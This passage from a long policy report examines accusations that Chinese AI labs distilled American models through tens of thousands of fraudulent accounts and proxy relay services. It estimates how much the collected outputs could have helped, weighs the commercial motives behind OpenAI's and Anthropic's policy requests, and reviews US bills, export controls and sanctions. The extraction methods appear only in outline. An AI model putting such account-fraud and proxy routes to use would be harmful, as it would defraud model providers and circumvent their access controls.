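Lambert tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's figures the day after they came out, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples. Lambert thought that Chinese labs could make good use of ten times as many, and that the tokens collected were therefore enough to improve their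 models noticeably.

The exchanges contain few tokens compared with a full training run. On Lambert's assumption, Moonshot's share was 34 to 85 billion tokens. Moonshot says it pre-trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its share of the exchanges would equal 0.2% to 0.5% of that. But tokens of careful reasoning are far more useful for training than tokens from random web pages, so the percentage understates their effect.

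Lambert's assumption may also be too generous. In agentic work, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation at every step, so a count of tokens per exchange includes much of the same text dozens of times. If Claude wrote 500 new tokens in an average exchange, the two companies got about 8 billion tokens from it, which is still a respectable fine-tuning set.

In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that they came from a small team that much of the company had never heard about. Anthropic's count for Alibaba reached 151 million exchanges in September. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, those exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 4% to 10% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba says it trained Qwen3. The real figure is probably much lower, for the reasons above, but Lambert's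 judgement about DeepSeek doesn't necessarily apply to Alibaba.

Labs often find it difficult to use a teacher model's text once they have it. Researchers have seen student models get worse after training on a good teacher's answers, and Lambert says the teams behind the leading open fine-tuning sets have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. Smaller models are often better teachers. If that also holds in China, access to the newest Claude matters less than Anthropic and Kratsios suggest.

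Reinforcement learning also limits how much distillation can help. Most of the computing power in this stage goes into producing the model's own attempts, which a lab can't buy from Anthropic. Developers now put a much larger share of their effort into this stage than in 2024, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less and less.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues, by contrast, that Chinese labs distil during reinforcement learning and that this is becoming more important. A lab could have an American model grade its own model's attempts, as DeepSeek reportedly did with Claude. Lambert replies that the numbers in DeepSeek's case were tiny, that such grading gives messy results, and that Fable would cost too much to use for this. Cost is a weaker objection for labs that buy access at large discounts on the grey market.

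Lambert does think distillation helps a great deal when a lab enters a field in which it has no good examples of its own. American models are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and a Chinese lab could get started by collecting a leading model's solutions. Distillation also saves computing power. A lab with plenty of chips can have its own models write training examples, while a lab with few chips can pay an American company for them. Lambert points out that getting around an API ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

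Lambert is not neutral, because US builders of open models also train on other companies' outputs and would suffer if the practice became disreputable. But Lambert published the assumptions behind the estimates, so readers can substitute their own.

Toner, whose work often concerns the threat from China, reached a similar conclusion in April, telling senators that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly. Toner said several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important. Some of those factors also involve copying. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files, many of them about AI chips. Even an idea that fits in one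 sentence can save a competitor months of work, and it wouldn't appear in a count of exchanges.

The history of the gap between the two countries' models also does little to settle the question. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that favours stronger action against distillation, estimated the gap from Epoch's index. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points. In a later comparison, K3 was 5 points behind Fable.

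The gap between American and Chinese models grew in 2025, when the agencies say the distillation campaigns were under way. If distillation were driving Chinese progress, the gap should have kept shrinking. This does not refute the agencies, because American developers may have sped up, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP itself says that convergence on the index cannot show how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from distillation.

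A cleaner test would be to cut the Chinese labs off from the models they distill. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would temporarily set some of them back. Independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

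## What did the reports ask for, and who would gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic attached policy requests to nearly all of their reports, and most of the requests would have helped their own business. The table shows what each company wanted and what the government was considering at the time.

| Date | From and to | Rival named | Decision then pending | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic to OSTP | DeepSeek | The AI Action Plan | Measures against chip smuggling |
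| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI to OSTP | DeepSeek | The AI Action Plan | Bans on Huawei chips and some Chinese models in allied countries, no country caps on chips, federal override of state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| Published 16 April 2025 | OpenAI to the House China committee | DeepSeek | The committee's report on DeepSeek | None in the published paragraph |
| 29 April 2025 | Anthropic to the Commerce Department | DeepSeek | Whether to keep the Diffusion Rule | Keep the rule, with three changes |
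| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI to the House China committee | DeepSeek | No obvious one | Government help against distillation |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic to the public and unnamed authorities | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Possible new limits on exports of chips and cloud services | Tighter export controls, coordinated action |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee | Alibaba | Bills on model theft and on remote access to chips | Tighter export controls as a penalty, clearer antitrust rules |

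The submissions to OSTP and the Commerce Department answered public calls for comment, so the government largely set their timing. The companies had more choice over timing in 2026. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, OpenAI sent its February memo while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. A warning then could make customers wary of the model before its release, but a company sincerely worried about distillation would also have been most worried at that time.

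### What OpenAI wanted

In March 2025 Lehane asked OSTP to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one, and to drop the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. He wanted the US to coordinate bans on Huawei's AI chips among these countries. He also suggested security conditions for their data centres, which could include a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks".

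OpenAI would gain from all of this. Without the caps, it could build or rent more data centres abroad. An operator in France who was barred from running DeepSeek's models, which are free to download, would have to use something else, possibly an OpenAI model.

The privacy argument doesn't fit the proposed ban very well. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes such restrictions, objected that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's app with its model. The app sends users' data to a service based in China. A French data centre that runs a downloaded copy of the model need not send DeepSeek anything, so the Chinese law on handing over user data has little bearing on it. Lehane's other worry, that the Communist Party could make DeepSeek tamper with a model, does apply to downloaded copies.

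Lehane also used competition with China to argue for policies that had little to do with Chinese companies. He wanted Washington to override state AI laws, which he said were easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. He asked for government help financing data centres and for faster approval of AI products for federal agencies. One criterion he suggested for this approval was that the seller have its own model in the top 20 on a recognised test, a requirement that OpenAI would meet easily but most start-ups would not.

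In its February 2026 memo, OpenAI recommended government action against distillation. Government help would make it cheaper for OpenAI to police its accounts, and any measure that worked would slow competitors that undercut OpenAI on price. These competitors were already winning American customers; FDD mentions that Airbnb and other large companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models for customer support and internal programming.

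### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about the caps. In an April 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, Anthropic defended them and asked for three changes to the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

The first concerned the middle tier, which contained most countries. Anthropic suggested letting these countries get more chips if they signed agreements with the US government to prevent smuggling. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting any data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would also have to align their export controls with those of the US, act against people in China using the chips remotely, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

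Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on orders without a licence, but did not propose a number. A smuggler who wanted 50,000 chips would need 30 orders at the existing limit but 100 if the limit were 500, and each extra order is another chance for someone to notice. Third, it asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

Anthropic stood to gain mainly from the caps. It told the department that power-grid components and AI chips were so scarce that companies could not build data centres both in the US and overseas in the near term. If that was right, limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for American companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic also applauded the administration's recent ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, where customers had ordered $16 billion worth. Nvidia could presumably use some of the manufacturing capacity freed by the ban to make chips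 that Anthropic might buy.

The proposed changes are less obviously self-serving. The agreements would have let some foreign customers buy more chips, and Anthropic would gain only indirectly from a better-funded BIS.

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for export controls in response to distillation. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to penalise China through controls on "advanced American compute", Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. But chip controls do not stop anyone from opening a fraudulent Claude account. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov that querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it.

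The best argument for tighter chip controls is that a company still needs chips to train on the exchanges it has collected. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, another Washington think tank, makes this argument and supports tighter controls. But distillation saves computing power, so a lab with fewer chips also has more reason to distil. Tighter controls could reduce what Chinese labs gain from each exchange while making them want more exchanges, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

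Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls before it published anything about distillation. It may believe that these controls are the right answer to both problems. But a company that started with distillation and looked for a solution would probably have put identity checks or action against proxy services first.

Anthropic's other request in June was a better fit. According to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026), it asked Congress to clarify antitrust law so that American developers could share information about detecting and preventing distillation. Competitors who exchange information about customers risk being accused of collusion. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law the next year. But distillers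 misuse a commercial service and don't need malware or a break-in, so CNAS considers it unclear whether the existing protections cover sharing information about them.

Companies need to share information because a distiller can send some prompts to OpenAI directly and others through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and each company then sees only part of the campaign. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints, of suspicious prompts. Two companies could then find out that they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

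Legal protection could also give the largest developers an advantage over smaller American companies. If the largest developers agreed on which traffic was suspicious, they might cut off a cheap reseller that had done nothing wrong. CNAS would exclude commercially sensitive information from the protection unless it related directly to the threat, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

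### What reporting cost

Both companies had to admit that their defences had failed, and Anthropic did so shortly before a planned public share sale that could value it at $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on such offerings, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba affair might attract investors by making Anthropic look strategically important, but he expected doubts about its future profits to outweigh this. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was more optimistic and thought copying could confirm Claude's value as the original.

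Anthropic's warnings about smuggling also led to a public quarrel with Nvidia, whose chips it needs. In the short term, Anthropic had good commercial reasons to stay quiet about both distillation and smuggling.

A developer that asked for export controls also risked having them applied to its own models. On 12 June 2026, two days after the date of Anthropic's letter to the senators, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to the commerce secretary, called this a significant new use of export-control powers. The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, according to a letter from senators (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

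The letter about Alibaba probably did not cause these controls, since the government's stated concern was the security of the models. But critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring the controls on itself by warning so often about the dangers of AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026, about five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic had even recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" in its April 2025 letter, though it almost certainly did not mean restrictions on its own customers' access to Claude.

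### Protectionism and copying

The Internet Governance Project called OpenAI's March 2025 proposals "neo-mercantilist", meaning they combined trade policy with an effort to increase American state power. It argued that OpenAI's phrase "democratic values" meant using OpenAI's product. It also considered Lehane hypocritical for praising free markets and complaining about state regulation while asking for new restrictions on Chinese technology.

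Much of this is fair, but the group overstated OpenAI's request when it wrote that OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models in all top-tier countries. Lehane had listed such a ban as one possible condition for data centres, and only for models that posed privacy and security risks. He may well have expected the condition to cover DeepSeek, which he had just described as a threat to its users' privacy and security. But it would not necessarily have covered every Chinese model, or stopped individuals in those countries from downloading one.

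Critics also object that American developers trained on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled the settlement when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit, which is a closer parallel to distillation because it concerns the mass collection of text from another company's service.

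Lehane told OSTP that OpenAI's models learn patterns from copyrighted works and create something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". A Chinese developer could say almost the same about training on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's best reply is that a chatbot trained on ChatGPT competes directly with ChatGPT, while one trained on a novel rarely replaces the novel. Many writers would dispute the point about novels, and the reply is weaker for news articles, because a chatbot can summarise them well enough that readers don't need the original.

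The objection is a good reason to have less sympathy for OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps to make them follow the rules they want for others, but it is not evidence about whether employees of DeepSeek or Alibaba opened the accounts.

### The companies' best replies

OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that hardly anyone else could have reported distillation. Academics and journalists cannot see the companies' logs, so the first reports were likely to come from companies with something to gain.

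Cloud companies also have similar logs for any model they host, as CNAS points out. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing. Amazon also offers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and it doesn't need any particular developer to stay ahead. The public reports that CNAS relies on all come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which develop leading models, as you would expect if companies mainly report distillation when it hurts them. But Amazon also promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with model developers, which would be a reason to keep quiet even if it had found distillation.

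Anthropic can also point out that it supported chip controls before it accused anyone of distillation. Amodei defended them in January 2025, 13 months before the company published its first figures on distillation. Anthropic therefore did not invent a policy to exploit the accusations. It could still have had a selfish motive, since a company that already wants a policy has a reason to publish whatever supports it.

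### Did they report American companies?

A company that only wanted to stop distillation would presumably complain about American distillers too. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Musk first answered that AI companies generally do this, then said "Partly" when Savitt took that as a yes.

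Musk gave no dates or amounts in this exchange, and added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) suggested that he might feel entitled to distill OpenAI's models because he helped start the company. His admission is more direct than any DeepSeek has made. It is also embarrassing for xAI, which had itself accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to Mahmood.

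OpenAI is not known to have reported xAI's distillation to the government. Its lawyer raised it in court, where it could damage Musk's case. OpenAI's different treatment of xAI and DeepSeek could have innocent explanations. The House China committee has no particular reason to investigate a company in California, and OpenAI can sue xAI far more easily than DeepSeek. OpenAI might also have learned about xAI's distillation only through the lawsuit, too late to include it in its February memo.

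The national-security argument also applies mainly to foreign companies. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" to include only work for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. An American company that used 20,000 fake accounts to copy Claude for its own purposes would not be committing adversarial distillation. This definition makes sense for a paper on Chinese power, but a law that used it would leave American developers free to copy each other's models in this way, even though they call it theft when Moonshot does it.

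Anthropic does not appear to have publicly accused an American company of distilling Claude. It would be surprising if no American company had distilled it, given Musk's remark about the industry.

xAI's case suggests that rivalry alone doesn't lead OpenAI to report a company to Washington. xAI competes with OpenAI for American customers at least as directly as DeepSeek does, but OpenAI had no obvious policy to gain by telling Congress about xAI. A complaint about DeepSeek, however, supported the government action OpenAI wanted.

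### Why did OpenAI sign the open-weight letter?

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI could have supported this policy, which would have hurt its Chinese competitors far more than a ban in some allied data centres. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, which does, was not among them but soon added its name, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported. Google joined that weekend.

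OpenAI had not clearly reversed its position. Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) two days earlier, but in that article an OpenAI spokesperson called Chinese advances "not an argument against openness". Lehane had also written in his March 2025 submission that the US needed both open and closed models.

OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaints. The text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention China. It defends distillation as a common technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. It recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for those efforts, which is consistent with everything OpenAI is known to have told Congress about DeepSeek.

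OpenAI also had its own open-weight models to protect, having released two in August 2025. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* quotes Altman explaining that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. A broad restriction on open weights could have stopped OpenAI from competing with those models for users.

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggested another reason: OpenAI may fear that the government will start deciding which models companies can offer. The June controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had just shown how suddenly this could happen to an American developer, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not explicitly oppose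 a ban.

A ban would have had commercial benefits for OpenAI. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models put downward pressure on prices, which customers would welcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) added that cheap open models could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins just as both prepared to sell shares. But it also said that restrictions could reduce those margins by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. Self-interest could therefore explain a decision for or against seeking a ban, so it doesn't explain much about why OpenAI decided as it did.

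Anthropic has a similar business and did not sign, but on 27 July Amodei still opposed a ban. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He also thought a ban would do little for security, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

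Amodei refused to sign the letter because he disagreed with its claims about safety. In his post for Anthropic, he gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted the government to restrict China's access to chips, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

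These policies would still slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which would have fewer chips and less of Claude's output to train on. The testing requirement would apply to Anthropic too, but it might be harder on Moonshot, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them if someone finds a problem later.

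## What did Washington do with the reports?

US officials repeated the developers' accusations about distillation, often with more certainty than the developers, and based several proposals on them. But by 6 December 2026 the government was not known to have penalised any Chinese company for distillation. It had done more about chips, largely because of its own investigations.

### A letter to Nvidia

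The House China committee printed part of OpenAI's letter in *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025, but mostly made recommendations on other matters, such as expanding export controls and enforcing them better, dealing with the risks of Chinese AI models, and preparing for strategic surprises in AI.

On the same day, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Nvidia, demanding answers about its sales to China and Southeast Asia and about whether and how its chips had ended up powering DeepSeek's models. The committee also accused Jensen Huang of ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. It presumably spoke of loopholes because selling the chip was legal if it met the new limits.

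A report on DeepSeek led to an inquiry into Nvidia because Congress can demand documents much more easily from a company in California than from one in Hangzhou. The committee relied on public reporting for the chip allegation, and OpenAI is not known to have contributed to it.

### The hearing and the White House memo

On 16 April 2026, a year later, the committee held a hearing on how China acquires American AI. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, quoted OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's figures. He also cited the committee's 2025 finding on DeepSeek, which had relied partly on OpenAI's letter, so the committee was hearing OpenAI's evidence again, this time as its own finding.

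Mahmood went further than the evidence allowed, testifying that Chinese AI development was "largely founded" on distillation. He argued that the best Chinese models stay a few months behind the American ones, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent gap. But on the index he used, the gap had shrunk sharply and then grown again. Even a constant gap could have other causes, such as Chinese researchers reading American papers. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

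A House investigation published around the same time provided better independent evidence. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the investigators examined public code for "relay" tools, which intercept requests to American models and reroute them. Programmers had copied and modified two of these tools about 11,000 times. Operators who built on them served customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for access to American models showed 50,000 transactions.

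This evidence came from code and listings that outsiders could also look at, not from a developer's logs. It is good evidence that the grey market is large and that well-known companies use it, but it cannot show what the customers did with the answers.

In his White House memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. The number resembles Anthropic's 24,000, but he also referred to information the government held, so he may have had other sources. He was more careful than Mahmood about the results, writing only that distilled models could appear to match the originals on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

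Kratsios promised to tell American developers about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices for defence. He also said the administration would explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but announced no penalties.

OpenAI had asked for best practices in its February memo, and Mahmood had endorsed the request. This request became the most popular of the developers' ideas. Representative Bill Huizenga included it in a bill on distillation, and in October lawmakers from both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write federal guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor made the openly commercial argument that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies. Guidance is easy to support because it doesn't require proof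 of who carried out an attack and gives China little reason to retaliate.

Xiao Qian, a Chinese security scholar quoted by ASIS International, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That describes the hearing fairly, but is less accurate about the investigation into proxies.

### The model theft bill

Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, the day before the hearing. His co-sponsor was John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee. A local radio report, WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, mentioned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported the threat.

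The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. To qualify, the extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically forbid such training. A developer could therefore partly decide what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms.

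The bill would cover any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not just Chinese companies. It could apply to a Canadian student who broke Anthropic's terms by training a small model on Claude's answers, but it would not apply to an American company that did the same on a huge scale.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, the use of coordinated accounts, and how closely the activity matched another model's development schedule. Anthropic had described the same kinds of evidence in February. Inferring purpose this way is reasonable because direct proof is usually in China, but ordinary use can produce some of the same patterns.

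Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to assess which foreign companies had carried out attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts. It would publish the names of recent attackers, and the president could freeze their assets in the US. The Commerce Department would publish best practices and set up a confidential channel for developers to report attacks.

Reporting would remain voluntary, so a developer could report one foreign company but not another that was a valuable customer. The State Department also could not publish confidential information from a developer without the developer's permission, so a foreign company might be put on the list without being able to see the main evidence against it.

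Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concerns that the list could depend too much on AI companies' disclosures instead of independently verified evidence. One suggested remedy is to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Another is to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would not cover the Canadian student if he used his own name.

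The bill would require the Commerce Department to decide within 210 days of enactment whether to put attackers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. But this requirement covers only attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its assessment. If officials used all the time allowed, it would cover about 30 days of activity and none of the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. Commerce could still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers.

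The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This version put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment. The attempt seems to have failed, since the amendment under Huizenga's name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

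### The November 2026 report

The House Homeland Security and China committees published their joint report on 20 November. They had started in April by asking American companies why they used Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) listed the "potential for unauthorized distillation" among the subjects the committees examined.

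The committees were more certain by the end. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The two Republican chairmen wrote in the foreword that "federal investigations" had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to replicate American capabilities. Their sources included the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, which itself drew on industry disclosures, so a developer's accusation could reach Congress as the result of a federal investigation.

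The committees also collected new evidence, including documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they chose Chinese models, but they have no special knowledge of how those models were trained. The classified briefings may have contained better evidence about distillation.

The chairmen cited an unnamed American developer's claim that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. NIST, a government body, separately judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. This doesn't confirm the comparison with Mythos, but it makes the chairmen's general warning about hacking much more credible.

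The committees recommended sharing more threat information with companies and penalising illicit extraction. The recommendations on sharing and defence take up about five pages, and those on penalties about one. The committees also blamed American firms for helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, a point that OpenAI and Anthropic had not emphasised in their reports.

### Legal tools

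Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes penalties, starting with the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply listed companies, and the government usually refuses it. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Anthropic's account of the campaigns would probably meet this standard if officials could verify it.

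The Entity List restricts exports, so it does little to stop distillation, which mainly requires an internet connection. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude in September 2026. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department had a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

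Sanctions would go further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency, freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security suggests first targeting individual engineers, proxy services and access to American cloud computing, then the laboratories if they continue. This would disrupt American companies that use the laboratories' services, and China could retaliate.

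Chinese officials reject the accusations. Beijing's most powerful countermeasure would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The US has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a long restriction could badly hurt its manufacturers.

A more basic problem with trade-secret law is that no court has clearly settled whether a large collection of a model's answers can be a trade secret. The model's weights are secret, but anyone who pays can get its answers. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that the ownership of data in AI systems is contested.

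The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may fit better because the distillers used false identities to get around restrictions. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would therefore need to base their case on the fraudulent access rather than on the training. Draft Senate text would help them by counting some systematic querying as unauthorised access to AI, though they would still struggle to arrest anyone in China.

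The antitrust protection that Anthropic wanted is hard to write without also letting developers share prices or shut out cheap resellers. Huizenga's reporting channel would reduce this risk because each developer would send information to the Commerce Department. Kratsios promised in a White House memo to help companies coordinate, but a memo cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

### What the developers did not get

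Two weeks after Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule, the administration withdrew it. That was closer to what OpenAI wanted, since it had favored dropping the rule's caps on computing power. That summer the administration also reversed the ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, a ban Anthropic had applauded.

In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X. A month later, according to Just Security, a senior official said the US believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

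On 12 June 2026, two days after the date of Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, the government imposed a licence requirement on exports of Anthropic's own newest models, which lasted 18 days. It had therefore restricted exports of the American models before it punished anyone for distilling them.

Anthropic may also have weakened the case for penalties by defending itself well against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced new defences and said they had cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, who had announced the "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek in 2025, then suggested that companies' technical defences could make immediate government action less necessary. Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other American companies adopted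 similar measures.

Congress was also considering restrictions that didn't depend on proving distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would ban ten Chinese companies' models, and other models distilled from them, at the Defense Department. Chinese developers would lose some American business under these measures, but their access to Claude and ChatGPT wouldn't be affected.

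### What was in force in December 2026

The most important new measures concerned chips. On 19 November the rule on renting chips remotely took effect, a year and a half after Anthropic asked for action on the problem. The Commerce Department then added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, and the others were connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips.

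The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024, before Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, which suggests the listing was not simply a response to that letter. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) says investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials later inspected Megaspeed's site. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of chips being diverted but did not say that any had been. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

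| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November, with 90 days for existing data centres to comply |
| Entity List restrictions on Apex and six Megaspeed-linked companies | In force; the department normally refuses licences |
| Case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China | In force since January |
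| Kratsios's memo on distillation | White House policy, without penalties |
| H.R. 8283 and the bill on NIST guidance | Not law |
| Bans on Chinese models in federal agencies and the Defense Department | Proposed; not known to have become law |
| Entity List action or sanctions specifically for distillation | None known |
| Licence requirement on Anthropic's models | Lifted on 30 June |
| Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

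The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributed Chinese developers' difficulties to the new chip rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

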